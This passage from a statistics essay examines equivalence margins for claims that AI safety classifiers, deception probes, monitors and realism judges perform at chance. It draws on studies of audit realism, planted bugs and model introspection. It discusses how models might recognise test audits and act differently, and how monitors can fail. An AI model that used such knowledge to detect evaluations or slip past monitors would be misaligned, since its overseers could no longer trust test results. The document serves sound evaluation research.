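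An upper limit is enough to claim that a monitor is useless as it stands. Reversing the scores of a monitor with an AUROC of 0.37 could improve it, but the operator would first need labelled bad outputs from the setting where it runs to discover that it is inverted. Reversal can also make a monitor worse on other inputs. On one prompt variant, Jayabahu's probe for Llama-3.1-8B classified every held-out ally trial correctly and had an AUROC of 0.080 on rival trials. Reversing it would fix the ranking of the rival trials but misclassify every ally trial, and an operator looking for deception doesn't know in advance which conversations are deceptive.

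Both limits, one above 0.5 and one below, are necessary if the claim is about what the activations contain, because someone else could reverse the probe or train a new one. Reward models usually need both too, since a preference against a class of responses changes training as much as a preference for it. The limits don't have to be equally far from 0.5. A developer who worries more about flattery than bluntness can set the stricter limit on the flattery side.

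### Is 50% the right centre for test material?

The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which a judge ranks an audit as more realistic than a real transcript. It equals one minus the judge's accuracy, so 50% means that the judge is guessing. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) uses this measure for audits in which an auditor model simulates the user and the computer systems around the model under test. The judge knows that one transcript in each pair is a test.

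Kissane and colleagues ran 50 audits in which the auditor set a debugging task with an impossible test and told the model not to modify the tests. The average win rate was 4.6% when the auditor made everything up and 32.8% when it could use real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. Even then, the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right in about two pairs out of three.

Win rates can also exceed 50%. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 as both the model under test and the judge, ordinary audits won 66% of pairings and refined ones 83%. The refinement made the audits more convincing but moved the win rate further from 50%, so the refined audits would do worse under a two-sided margin. If evaluators only worry that the model will recognise a test, a one-sided margin that rules out win rates below 45% is defensible. But Haiku evidently responds to some difference between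 the two kinds of transcript, so it could behave differently in each, and later training could teach it which kind is the audit.

The win rate is 50% by symmetry if both sets of transcripts are random samples from the same source and each is equally likely to appear first. Audits rarely satisfy the first condition, because evaluators test unusual and harmful situations. Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another and found that those with harmful requests won less often than harmless ones. A perfectly realistic audit of a harmful request would therefore win less than half the time and fail a test whose margin is centred on 50%.

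*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) measured the chance level instead of assuming it was 50%. Lim and Neo cut real coding sessions partway through, let an auditor continue them, and compared both the audits and the original sessions with 30 other real sessions. The originals won 43% of pairings and the audits won 42%. Both estimates fall outside limits of 45% and 55%, even though the originals are real. The difference between audits and originals was −1.2 percentage points (95% interval −4.0 to +1.5), so their win rates are equivalent within a margin of ±5 points.

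That result comes from only ten original sessions. Each audit is also identical to its source up to the cut, and the auditor added at most three exchanges, so the two win rates were bound to be similar.

Menon found in 2026 that judges have a position bias towards whichever transcript comes second. Moving the audit from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. If the gap is 40 points, placing the audit second in 60% of pairs instead of 50% adds 4 points to its win rate, which is most of a 5-point margin.

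Balancing the order removes this shift, but the bias still pulls the win rate towards 50%. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript in 90% of pairs, whatever it contains, and correctly recognises the audit in the other 10%. With balanced order, the audit wins 45% of all pairs, which is at the edge of the margin, even though it loses every pair that the judge decides on content. Showing each pair in both orders and counting how often the two verdicts agree would reveal the bias.

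Menon's results suggest that something similar happens with real judges. With balanced order, audits won 28% to 45% of pairs judged by Sonnet 4.5. But when Sonnet scored transcripts one at a time, none of the ten audits scored higher than any of the ten real conversations, which implies a win rate of 0%.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also found some intransitive win rates, where one kind of transcript usually beats a second, which usually beats a third, which usually beats the first. Two kinds with the same win rate against a common reference set may then be easy to tell apart when compared directly. Lim and Neo never compared an audit with its own source, so their result doesn't rule this out.

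The choice of opponents affects the win rate even without such cycles. Ahlqvist and colleagues had an auditor re-create 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages. When paired against all 50 real sessions, refined re-creations won 33% of pairings for Sonnet 4.6 and 27% for Opus 4.8. When paired only against the original session for the same task, they won less than 20% for both models. Matching the tasks better justifies centring the margin on 50%, and here it also made the test harder to pass.

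### A model's answers and its activations

Ferrara's study of introspection, which asked models whether their own computation had been altered, shows how much a claim depends on which classifier it covers. Each altered run is matched with a sham run, which uses the same benchmark question but alters nothing. The AUROC of 0.5007 for the models' answers comes from 11,216 such pairs and only two of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3.

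Ferrara reports the smallest margin at which the equivalence test would pass, rather than choosing a margin beforehand. At the 5% level, that margin is about 0.11 percentage points of AUROC. The test also passes with a margin of 0.15 points, with a p-value below 0.0001.

The sample size alone can't explain such a tight bound. If the models had answered yes or no by tossing a coin, 11,216 pairs would give a standard error of about 0.0033 and a smallest supported margin of about 0.6 points. Ferrara's p-values imply a standard error of only about 0.0002. For yes-or-no answers to independent pairs, the standard error near chance is

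SE = ½ √(q / n)

where n is the number of pairs and q is the share in which the two answers differ. Solving for q gives about 0.2%, or roughly 20 pairs. In all the others, the model gave the same answer whether or not Ferrara had altered its computation.

Near-constant answers therefore explain the bound. In a smaller set of trials, every readable answer from Qwen was that nothing had changed, across 94 altered runs and 96 sham runs. Mistral reported a change in 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs. Ferrara also had the models always give their most likely answer, so an alteration that made "yes" more likely, but still less likely than "no", would not change the answer.

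The bound is valid for the answers themselves, but it is easy to obtain. A model that always says "no" has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, and 29 pairs with no differing answers are enough to pass at ±0.05. This result is weak evidence about the underlying scores, as it would be for a monitor whose threshold is so high that it flags nothing.

Qwen's answers did not distinguish altered runs from sham runs, but its stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). Its average confidence that nothing had changed was 0.86 in sham runs and 0.62 in altered ones. Linear probes on the activations separated the two kinds of run better.

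| What separates altered from sham runs | Result | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers, Qwen and Mistral | AUROC 0.5007 | 11,216 pairs |
| Qwen's stated confidence | AUROC 0.647 | 190 answers |
| Linear probe on Mistral, at the altered layer | 75.0% accuracy | 48 runs |
| Linear probe on Qwen, at the altered layer | 95.8% accuracy | 48 runs |
| Linear probes on both models, at later layers | No errors | 48 runs each |

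Ferrara concludes that the information is present in the activations but is lost before the verbal report. The 48-run test sets are small, but in 200 repetitions with shuffled labels, no probe did as well as those with the real labels.

Unreadable answers weaken the bound further. Ferrara drops any pair with an unreadable answer, and altered runs produce more such answers. Counting them as reports of no change moves d′ from 0.004 to −0.122. For a yes-or-no answer, that corresponds to an AUROC as low as 0.476, which is far outside the 0.15-point bound but well within ±0.05.

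An overseer could use unreadable answers as a signal. In a broader set of trials on three models, 14.4% of altered runs and 11.1% of sham runs gave unreadable answers, so a rule that flagged every such run would have an AUROC of about 0.517.

### One classifier, every classifier in a set, or any classifier

One equivalence test can support the claim that Qwen's yes-or-no answers do not separate altered runs from sham runs, because that claim is about one classifier. The claim doesn't extend to Qwen's stated confidence, even though the answers and the confidence come from the same model in the same trials.

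A claim about every classifier in a set requires each one to pass its own test. A test of the average is not enough, because 19 probes at 0.50 and one at 0.70 average 0.51. No correction for multiple testing is needed, because if the claim is false, at least one classifier lies outside the margin, and that classifier has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Ferrara's statement that none of the eight models answered better than chance doesn't meet this standard, because the equivalence bound covers only two of them. The other six contributed between 10 and 88 complete pairs each. One of these, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, had an AUROC of 0.417 on 12 pairs, which can't pass at ±0.05 because the estimate is outside the margin. Ferrara found no evidence of introspection in these six models but didn't show that they were equivalent to chance.

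No number of tests can show that every possible classifier would perform at chance. That requires an argument about the two classes themselves, such as an upper bound on the total variation distance between them. If a model outputs "no" in every run, no classifier can beat chance from that word alone, because it is the same for both classes. But a classifier clearly can beat chance using the activations in Ferrara's study.

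Failed probes don't establish it either. Suppose the activations in Jayabahu's game recorded only the prescribed answer and whether the user was a rival. Together these determine the secret bit, which equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. But no weighted sum of the two features captures that rule, so a linear probe trained on an even mix of cases would perform at chance.

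A claim's use determines how broad it must be. An operator who wants to drop one monitor needs to know only that this monitor fails. Someone who wants to rule out activation monitoring has to consider probes that nobody has trained yet. A claim about test material has to cover the model under test, which may be a better judge than the evaluators' model. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 differed greatly in their ability to spot the same audits.

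### Picking the best of many probes

Suppose a researcher trains 20 probes that are all exactly at chance and tests them on the same 500 outputs per class. Each AUROC has a standard error of 0.018. If the errors are independent, the best probe will score about 1.87 standard errors above 0.5 by luck, an AUROC of about 0.534. If the researcher may also reverse any probe's scores, the best AUROC rises to about 0.539. The effect is smaller if the probes make similar mistakes.

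The ordinary 90% interval around 0.534 runs from 0.504 to 0.564. It excludes chance, so the probe seems to have a faint signal. It also extends beyond 0.55, so the probe fails the equivalence test. But on fresh data, the probe's expected AUROC is 0.5 again.

The same luck makes it hard to show that all 20 probes are useless. With 500 outputs per class, one useless probe has a 73% chance of passing at ±0.05, but the chance that 20 independent ones all pass is about 0.2%. Raising the chance that all 20 pass to 80% takes about 1,170 outputs per class, twice as many as a single probe needs for an 80% chance.

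A less demanding approach is to pick the probe that scores best on one dataset and test only that probe on another. This supports the narrower claim that picking the best of these 20 probes gave the operator nothing useful, because a better probe may have scored lower on the first dataset by chance.

Ahlqvist and colleagues ran into this problem when they let an auditor try several versions of each audit and kept the most realistic one. For Sonnet 4.6, the chosen versions had a win rate of 25.8% on the comparisons used to choose them and 17.6% on held-out comparisons. For Opus 4.8, the win rate fell from 4.6% to 1.6%, below the 2.0% win rate of ordinary audits.

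Qwen's AUROC of 0.647 for stated confidence was also the highest of eight. It is about 3.8 standard errors above chance, so it would remain significant after correcting for eight comparisons. The second-highest, GLM-4-9B's 0.571, would not.

### What a positive control adds

A classifier can also perform at chance because the experiment is broken, for example if the labels are scrambled or the software cuts off the answers. Ferrara also tested Qwen3-14B, but its reasoning used up the 128 tokens allowed for an answer, so only 5 of its 384 trials produced a readable answer. Ferrara excluded the model rather than count it as one that can't introspect.

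An equivalence test can't detect such faults, and many of them make a classifier more likely to pass. A positive control, a test case with a known difference, can reveal them. Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to report one kind of alteration and ran it through the same procedure. The copy reported a change in all 100 runs with alterations it hadn't seen in training and in none of the 100 sham runs. The prompts, parsing and scoring therefore work when a model can report a change. The linear probes address a separate worry, that the alterations in the main experiment were too weak to leave any trace.

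In Lim and Neo's study, audits the auditor invented from scratch served the same purpose. Their win rate was 29%, against 43% for real sessions, so the judge could tell at least some invented transcripts from real ones. But detecting a 14-point gap doesn't show that the judge would detect a 5-point gap.

Diluting a strong control with sham runs gives a more demanding one, with a difference just beyond the margin. If 15% of the runs labelled "altered" really are altered and the rest are shams, a perfect detector has an AUROC of 0.575. With 1,000 runs per class, the 90% interval is about 0.566 to 0.584, so a sound procedure should not declare equivalence at ±0.05. If it does, its verdict on the real classifier can't be trusted.

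## Is 0.5 ± 0.05 an arbitrary margin?

Two studies from 2026 each declared a margin and passed the equivalence test. Both would have failed with a slightly narrower margin, so the reasons for choosing those margins matter.

### Planted bugs and historical bugs

The benchmark *WitnessGym* contains 1,300 bugs that a coding agent planted in real Java projects. To check whether they look like bugs developers made, the researchers matched a sample of 700 with 700 historical bugs by project and edit size. Two language models, GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged both sets from the code changes alone, without labels or commit messages. Each model judged every patch individually three times and every pair twice, once in each order.

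For each measure, the whole 90% interval had to lie between 0.45 and 0.55. The appendix calls this margin "study-specific" and explains it only as allowing deviations of less than five percentage points, which restates the number without justifying it.

The last column of the table gives the smallest supported margin, which is the distance from 0.5 to the farther end of the interval.

| Measure | Judge | Estimate | 90% interval | Smallest supported margin |
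|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise accuracy | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.516 | 0.491 to 0.542 | 0.042 |
| Pairwise accuracy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.521 | 0.496 to 0.546 | 0.046 |
| Pairwise AUROC | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.517 | 0.487 to 0.546 | 0.046 |
| Pairwise AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.524 | 0.495 to 0.553 | 0.053 |
| Single-patch accuracy | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.517 | 0.501 to 0.534 | 0.034 |
| Single-patch accuracy | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.521 | 0.505 to 0.537 | 0.037 |
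| Single-patch AUROC | GPT-5.6-Terra | 0.512 | 0.494 to 0.531 | 0.031 |
| Single-patch AUROC | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.513 | 0.494 to 0.531 | 0.031 |

On pairwise accuracy, the main measure, both judges pass at ±0.05 but would fail at ±0.04. On single-patch accuracy, both intervals lie entirely above 0.5, so the judges probably have a slight ability to spot planted bugs, though it is small enough to count as equivalent to chance. The evidence for this ability is weaker for GPT-5.6-Terra, whose 95% interval would just include 0.5.

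Claude's pairwise AUROC is the one failure, because its interval reaches 0.5525. For this measure, the judge states how likely it is that the left patch is the more realistic one, and the AUROC shows how well that probability separates pairs with the historical patch on the left from pairs with it on the right. Under the equal-variance Gaussian model, the same margin is stricter here than on the other measures:

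1. Suppose historical patches score d′ higher for realism than planted ones, in standard deviations.
2. The left score minus the right score then averages +d′ when the historical patch is on the left and −d′ when it is on the right. Its standard deviation is √2.
3. The two kinds of pair are therefore 2d′/√2, or √2 × d′, apart, and the AUROC is Φ(d′).

Pairwise AUROC reaches 0.55 at a d′ of 0.126, pairwise accuracy at 0.178, and single-patch accuracy at 0.251. A margin of ±0.05 is therefore twice as strict for pairwise AUROC, the measure that failed, as for single-patch accuracy. Claude's pairwise AUROC interval failed the test but limits d′ to about 0.13, while its pairwise accuracy interval passed and allows a d′ of up to 0.16. If the model is roughly right, the failed test gives stronger evidence that the patches look alike than the passed one does.

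The judges' choices often changed when the order of the patches changed. GPT-5.6-Terra chose the same patch both times in 479 of the 700 pairs, and Claude in 450. As with the judges of audit realism, inconsistent pairs pull the accuracy towards 50%. Among the consistent pairs, GPT-5.6-Terra chose the historical patch 52.4% of the time and Claude 53.3%, and both 90% intervals extend beyond 56%. The result at ±0.05 therefore depends on including the inconsistent pairs. Leaving them out isn't clearly right, though, since a judge may choose inconsistently because it can't tell the patches apart.

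As a positive control, the researchers added unnatural comments and pointless helper functions to 100 planted bugs. GPT-5.6-Terra then chose correctly in 92% of comparisons and Claude in 84.5%, both above the required 80%. This shows that the judges can recognise clumsy edits under this procedure, but not that they would detect a difference just outside the margin.

### Real students and simulated ones

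*BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that imitates how beginners learn to program, including their mistakes and dead ends. In a test with 71 people, each person classified 12 recordings of code being written, half from real students and half simulated, which gave 852 judgments. The participants were right 52.8% of the time. They judged 62.2% of the real recordings and 56.6% of the simulated ones to be real.

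The study set its margin at ±0.3 on d′. The estimate was 0.15, with a standard error of 0.087, and the test passed with a p-value of 0.038. The smallest margin that would have passed is 0.15 + 1.645 × 0.087, or about 0.29, only slightly below the 0.3 used.

Wang and colleagues call 0.3 a "negligible effect size", though it lies between the conventional labels of small and medium. It corresponds to an AUROC of Φ(0.3/√2), or about 0.58, and to a best balanced accuracy of 0.56. The smallest margin their results support is 5.6 percentage points of accuracy, so the study would have failed at *WitnessGym*'s margin of ±0.05.

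Its standard error is also probably too small. The value of 0.087 would be right for 852 independent judgments, but these came from only 71 people. A general tendency to answer "real" matters little, because everyone saw as many simulated recordings as real ones. But some people may be better judges than others, and some recordings may fool nearly everyone. If the resulting correlations between judgments raise the variance by more than about 17%, the test no longer passes at ±0.3. With 12 judgments per person, a correlation of 0.016 between the correctness of one person's answers would raise it that much.

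### A multiple of the measurement noise

Some researchers derive the margin from how much a result already varies. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes to predict a language model's errors from its activations. Each probe was scored by the correlation between its output and the model's error on each token, after controlling for the model's confidence. Carmichael wanted to show that a small neural network is no better as a probe than a linear one, and set a margin of ±0.03 on the difference in correlation, averaged over ten models.

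The stated basis for the margin is how much the correlation depends on which layer of the model the probe reads. Choosing another of the three best layers would change the correlation by less than 0.015, and the margin is twice that limit.

A margin can be set at the size of the difference an incidental choice would produce, on the grounds that nobody should care about a smaller one. But a smaller difference can still matter if it is consistent, such as a slight bias in a reward model, because it doesn't average out over repeated use as noise does.

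Basing the margin on noise also rewards bad measurement, since a noisier experiment gets a wider margin. The margin also depends on which noise the researcher measures. Carmichael lists the variation between layers for six models, and it ranges from 0.0005 to 0.009. Doubling those values would give margins between 0.001 and 0.018, all narrower than 0.03.

A better check compares the margin with differences that matter in the same study. Carmichael treats a correlation of 0.15 or less as no usable signal and 0.21 or more as healthy. A difference of 0.03 is half of that gap, so it is hard to dismiss as noise. When Carmichael tuned the neural networks' settings, they beat the linear probes by more than 0.03 in eight of 11 comparisons, and by as much as 0.067, so the equivalence holds only for networks trained with the same settings as the linear probes.

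Noise is more useful as a lower limit on the margin. If repeating an experiment changes the AUROC by 0.02, a claim of equivalence within ±0.01 is unlikely to replicate, however the researcher justifies that margin.

### A share of a known effect

Drug regulators have a more developed method. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is not much worse than an established one. Researchers usually run this kind of trial because giving patients a placebo would be unethical. In its 2016 guidance on these trials, the US Food and Drug Administration derives the margin in two steps.

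1. Past trials show how much better the established drug is than a placebo. The regulator takes the cautious end of the 95% interval for that effect. A new drug that falls short of the established one by this whole amount may do nothing.
2. Doctors and statisticians decide how much of the effect patients can afford to lose. In trials of heart drugs they often choose half.

Suppose an established drug prevents six heart attacks per 100 patients, with an interval from four to eight. The cautious estimate is four, so the new drug is allowed to prevent at most two fewer than the established one.

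The same steps work for a classifier if there is a reference detector of known value. Suppose a probe detects deception with an AUROC of 0.70 and an interval from 0.66 to 0.74. The lower end of the interval, a cautious estimate of the probe's performance, is 0.16 above chance. Half of that gives a margin of ±0.08.

Half is a strange share to use here, though, because a drug trial is meant to show that the new drug keeps most of a known effect, while someone claiming chance performance has to show that the classifier has almost none of it. A tenth would fit that claim better and would give a margin of ±0.016. But nothing in the method determines whether to use a half or a tenth, so the margin still depends on an arbitrary choice.

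Usefulness isn't proportional to the AUROC's distance from chance either. In the earlier example of reviewing flagged outputs, lowering a Gaussian monitor's AUROC from 0.70 to 0.60 halved its distance from chance but removed almost all of its net benefit.

The choice of reference matters just as much. In *WitnessGym*, the lower ends of the positive controls' intervals were 87% and 78.5%. A margin of five percentage points is 14% and 18% of the distance from chance to those lower ends. These shares look small partly because the added edits were deliberately conspicuous. With subtler edits, the same share would have given a narrower margin. Drug regulators limit this choice by requiring evidence that the established drug works in similar patients under similar conditions, but few safety classifiers have a comparable record.

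### What the sample can resolve

Lakens's fallback is to set the margin at the smallest effect the study can reliably detect. For the AUROC, the arithmetic is short.

1. With n outputs in each class, no ties and independent scores, the variance of the observed AUROC near 0.5 is about 1/(6n). The standard error is therefore 0.408/√n.
2. The equivalence test passes if the observed AUROC lies within δ − 1.645 standard errors of 0.5.
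3. If the classifier is exactly at chance, its observed AUROC lies within 1.28 standard errors of 0.5 in 80% of samples. For 80% power, δ therefore has to be at least 1.645 + 1.28 = 2.93 standard errors.
4. Solving for the sample size gives n = 1.43/δ².

Halving the margin quadruples the sample. The requirement rises even faster if the classifier is slightly better than chance, as the last column shows.

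| Margin on AUROC | Outputs per class if the true AUROC is 0.50 | Outputs per class if it is 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 570 | 680 |
| ±0.03 | 1,590 | 2,580 |
| ±0.02 | 3,600 | 10,300 |
| ±0.01 | 14,300 | No number is enough |

Normally the researcher chooses the margin and uses the formula to calculate the sample size. The fallback is to calculate the margin from the sample size instead, which gives ±1.2/√n for n outputs per class. With 100 outputs per class, the margin would be ±0.12, so an AUROC of 0.62 would still fall within it.

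Critics can fairly call this circular. The margin is meant to define which effects are too small to matter, but here it depends on which effects the study was too small to detect. Whatever its sample size, the study also has an 80% chance of declaring equivalence for a classifier at chance, so passing the test reveals little about how good the evidence is. In its defence, the result still correctly states which effects the data rule out. "We can exclude an AUROC above 0.62" is useful to other researchers, as long as nobody reports it as "the probe is at chance".

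Both studies described earlier chose margins close to the narrowest their data could test with 80% power. With *WitnessGym*'s standard errors, that limit is about ±0.045 on pairwise accuracy. At ±0.04, judges who were guessing would have passed the equivalence test only about 64% of the time. For Wang and colleagues, the limit is about ±0.25 on d′, assuming independent judgments. Neither paper gives this as the reason for its margin, and it may be a coincidence.

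### Clustered judgments and paired outputs

The formula assumes independent scores. When several come from the same conversation, prompt or patch, the correlation that limits pooling also increases the required sample, by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of scores per group and ρ is their correlation. Suppose each conversation supplies ten outputs of one class, with a correlation of 0.1. The factor is 1.9, so a margin of ±0.05 takes about 1,080 outputs per class, from 108 conversations. With 50 outputs per conversation the factor is 5.9, and the study needs about 3,360 outputs from 67 conversations. Collecting more from each conversation saves few conversations, because the number can never fall below 57.

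In *WitnessGym*, GPT-5.6-Terra judged each pair of patches in both orders and chose the same patch both times in 68.4% of pairs. Independent guesses would agree half the time, so this agreement implies a correlation of about 0.37. With two judgments per pair, that correlation multiplies the variance of the estimated accuracy by 1.37, so the 1,400 judgments are about as precise as 1,020 independent ones.

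The researchers allowed for dependence between judgments of related patches by bootstrapping whole groups. They drew 10,000 new samples from their data, keeping each group's judgments together. If they had treated the judgments as independent, the upper end of GPT-5.6-Terra's interval for pairwise accuracy would have been 53.8% instead of 54.2%, and the judge would have passed at ±0.04.

Pairing can instead reduce the required sample size. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) calculates how many test questions a developer needs to show that a compressed model is as accurate as the original. Compression here means storing a model's weights at lower precision so that it is cheaper to run. Both models answer the same questions, so only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong add to the variance. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a margin of ±2 percentage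 points requires 2,164 questions, compared with 7,727 if each model had its own questions.

These figures are somewhat too low because Singh's formula uses 0.84 where the calculation above uses 1.28. The lower value is right for a test with one limit. With two limits and no true difference, samples of this size pass about 60% of the time instead of the stated 80%. Passing 80% of the time on MMLU takes about 3,000 questions.

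### An exact calculation for detection rates

The normal approximation is poor for detection rates near 1%, where a test's result may depend on a handful of flagged outputs. The binomial distribution gives exact answers.

Suppose a researcher wants to show that a monitor detects less than 3% of bad outputs at a threshold with a 1% false positive rate. A monitor at chance would detect 1%.

1. The null hypothesis is that the monitor detects at least 3%.
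2. The researcher collects 303 bad outputs. If the true detection rate is 3%, the probability that the monitor flags four or fewer of them is 4.96%. This is just under 5%, so the claim succeeds with up to four flags.
3. A monitor at chance flags four or fewer with a probability of 81%, so the study has adequate power.

The error probability of an exact test changes in jumps because the number of flags is a whole number. With 302 bad outputs, the probability in the second step is 5.05%, just over the 5% limit, so the researcher may accept at most three flags. A monitor at chance then passes only 64% of the time.

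The threshold also has to give the intended false-positive rate. If it actually gives 2%, a monitor at chance also flags 2% of the bad outputs and passes the test only 27% of the time. The researcher needs enough harmless outputs to set the threshold accurately, and the 303 bad outputs have to be independent.

With a margin of ±0.05 on this metric, any detection rate below 6% would count as equivalent to chance. 78 bad outputs are enough to test that claim. The test passes if the monitor flags at most one of them, which a monitor at chance does 82% of the time.

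### Is a convention better than nothing?

Operational need is the only justification based on the classifier's purpose. But the break-even calculation requires costs and base rates that researchers often lack, and even with those fixed, it gave AUROC margins from ±0.02 to ±0.185. Given that range, a researcher may well prefer a round number that other people use.

Conventional margins can work. Regulators accept a generic drug if the 90% confidence interval for the ratio of its absorption to the original's lies between 80% and 125%. Those limits rest on a medical judgement that differences of about 20% rarely matter to patients, and regulators narrow them for drugs where a small change in dose is dangerous. A margin of ±0.05 on AUROC has no comparable history. Its resemblance to the 5% significance level may explain some of its appeal.

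The best argument for the ± 0.05 margin is that many researchers use none. Singh audited claims that compressed models perform as well as their originals, taken from method papers, official model descriptions and software vendors' documentation. Of the 17 claims, 16 met the audit's criteria, and none of their sources stated in advance how large a difference would be acceptable. Ten used words such as "negligible", and the other six gave only the measured result. Singh doesn't call any of the claims false, and 16 sources are too few to represent the field.

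Without a margin, readers can miss how little an evaluation is able to show. Singh also reanalysed 1,707 public comparisons between compressed and original models, using a margin of ±2 percentage points. Among 1,398 comparisons of older, community-made models, the data established equivalence in only 4.9% and showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference in 69.2%. For 309 comparisons of newer models from one vendor, the shares were 17.2% and 77.7%.

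Claims about classifiers also lack stated margins. Carmichael tested a probe on fluent false statements from three models and describes the AUROCs of 0.499, 0.568 and 0.556 as near chance, without stating a margin. Two of these values fall outside 0.5 ± 0.05 even before allowing for sampling error. A shared convention, even one with a crude origin, would have made this clear.

A convention also makes studies comparable. *WitnessGym* and *BEAGLE* both report equivalence to chance, but a reader has to convert d′ into AUROC or accuracy to see that *BEAGLE* allowed a larger departure. A fixed margin also leaves less room to pick a convenient one, particularly after seeing the data. The choice of margin affected the count in Singh's audit of claims that rested on too few test questions. With a uniform margin of 2 points, the count was one of 12. When Singh instead used the largest difference each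 source had reported as its margin, the count rose to five. Singh later withdrew this reading because a measured result isn't a margin, and the final count was one of 11.

The case against the convention is that the practical meaning of ±0.05 depends on how the classifier is used. An AUROC of 0.55 can be useless for flagging single outputs but still informative when an operator pools the scores of 100 outputs. A single margin can't be right for both uses, and relying on a familiar one may discourage researchers from asking which use applies to them.

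A fixed margin still leaves the researcher free to choose the metric. In *WitnessGym*, ±0.05 allowed a separation (d′) of 0.126 on pairwise accuracy and 0.251 on single-patch accuracy. *WitnessGym* named pairwise accuracy as its main measure and reported the measure that failed, so readers can see the difference. Someone who reported only single-patch accuracy could use the same margin and allow twice the separation.

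## Must the margin be fixed before the data are seen?

The usual rule is that researchers must fix the margin before they see any data. An equivalence test has at most a 5% risk of wrongly declaring a classifier equivalent to chance, but only if the margin doesn't depend on the results. Some statisticians now argue that researchers should report the tightest bound their data support instead of testing against a fixed margin.

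### What happens if the analyst picks the margin afterwards

Suppose a probe's true AUROC is 0.55, the lowest value at which anyone would want to use it. An analyst tests the probe on 1,000 outputs per class, so the standard error is 0.0129. If she fixed the margin at ±0.05 in advance, she would wrongly declare the probe equivalent to chance 5% of the time.

Instead, she looks at the results, tries margins of ±0.01, ±0.02 and so on, and declares equivalence at the narrowest one that passes. If the observed AUROC is 0.55, the 90% interval runs from 0.529 to 0.571, and she reports equivalence at ±0.08 with a p-value of 0.01. How often she declares equivalence depends on the widest margin she is willing to report.

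| Widest margin the analyst will report | Chance of declaring this probe equivalent to chance |
|---|---|
| ±0.05 | 5% |
| ±0.06 | 19% |
| ±0.07 | 46% |
| ±0.08 | 75% |
| ±0.09 | 93% |
| ±0.10 | 99% |

An analyst who would accept any margin always declares equivalence, so the words "equivalent to chance" tell her readers nothing.

Her more specific statement, that the AUROC is within 0.08 of chance, is much more reliable. For this probe, a statement of that form is false only if she picks a margin of ±0.05 or less. A probe that passes at a narrower margin also passes at ±0.05, so she makes a false statement at most 5% of the time. Picking the margin after seeing the data therefore makes the verdict that the probe performs at chance unreliable, but the stated bound on its AUROC can still be trusted. The two sides of the dispute disagree mainly about whether the verdict or the bound matters.

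### The case against data-dependent margins

Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?*, describe a case they call pathological, in which the researcher sets the margin just beyond the end of the confidence interval that is farther from zero. If the 90% interval for an effect runs from −0.2 to 0.5, the researcher might set the margin at ±0.51. A researcher who does this will always declare equivalence, even when the true effect lies outside the margin.

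They also simulated milder cases by mixing margins of this kind with margins drawn independently of the data. The more strongly the margin correlated with the data, the more often the test wrongly declared equivalence. Campbell and Gustafson conclude that the margin must be independent of the data, which isn't quite the same as requiring it to be fixed in advance.

One of their examples is a trial of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin. The manufacturer had planned to show that adding Afrezza to a standard drug worked better than adding an older treatment, but the trial failed to show this. Nobody had specified a margin for the weaker claim that Afrezza was not much worse. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applied one after the trial, but the data hadn't influenced it because it was the agency's standard margin for insulins, a difference of 0.4 percentage points in a measure of blood sugar.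 The upper end of the 95% interval was 0.3, so the FDA accepted the weaker claim.

Fixing a margin in advance doesn't make it a good one. Two trials of the anticoagulant ximelagatran used a pre-specified margin of two percentage points in the rate of strokes and similar events, and the drug met it in both. An FDA advisory committee then judged the margin too generous, and the agency refused to approve the drug, partly because of concerns about liver damage.

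European regulators advised in 2000 that researchers may narrow a pre-specified margin after seeing the data but may not widen it. Campbell and Gustafson point out that this rewards researchers who specify the widest possible margin and then narrow it to fit the data. They recommend that an independent party set the margin, because researchers have an incentive to publish.

A researcher who forgot to set a margin for a safety classifier in advance could still set one independently of the data by asking an operator who hasn't seen the results what detection rate would make the classifier worth running. If the researcher instead chose among several published margins after checking which ones the results satisfy, the margin would depend on the data.

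*Issues of simultaneous tests for noninferiority and superiority* (Ng, 2003) raises a different objection. Drug companies sometimes use one trial to test both whether a new drug is better than an old one and whether it is at least not much worse. Other statisticians had argued that this needs no correction for multiple testing because the hypotheses are nested. Ng accepts the argument but observes that it would let researchers test any number of nested hypotheses without correction, which is much like choosing the hypothesis after seeing the data.

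As the number of nested hypotheses grows, the probability that an identical second study would reject the same hypothesis as the first approaches 50%.

1. The first study's upper limit is its observed AUROC plus 1.645 standard errors. The analyst sets the margin just beyond that limit.
2. The second study passes at this margin only if its own upper limit is lower.
3. Both studies have the same standard error, so this requires the second observed AUROC to be lower than the first.
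4. The two studies are identical, so either one is equally likely to have the lower AUROC.

In the example above, rounding the margin up to the next 0.01 raises the second study's chance of passing to about 61%. By comparison, a study designed with 80% power at a fixed margin has an 80% chance of passing each time if the classifier is exactly at chance.

Ng's argument is a good reason not to present "equivalent at ±0.08" as a confirmed result. It is a weaker objection to reporting the upper limit, because the limit can be correct even if a second study would produce a higher one half the time.

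### Reporting a bound instead

Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, argue that researchers should report an upper bound on the effect instead of testing at a fixed margin. The bound exceeds the true effect with probability at least 1 − α, where α is fixed in advance. They obtain the bound by inverting a family of tests.

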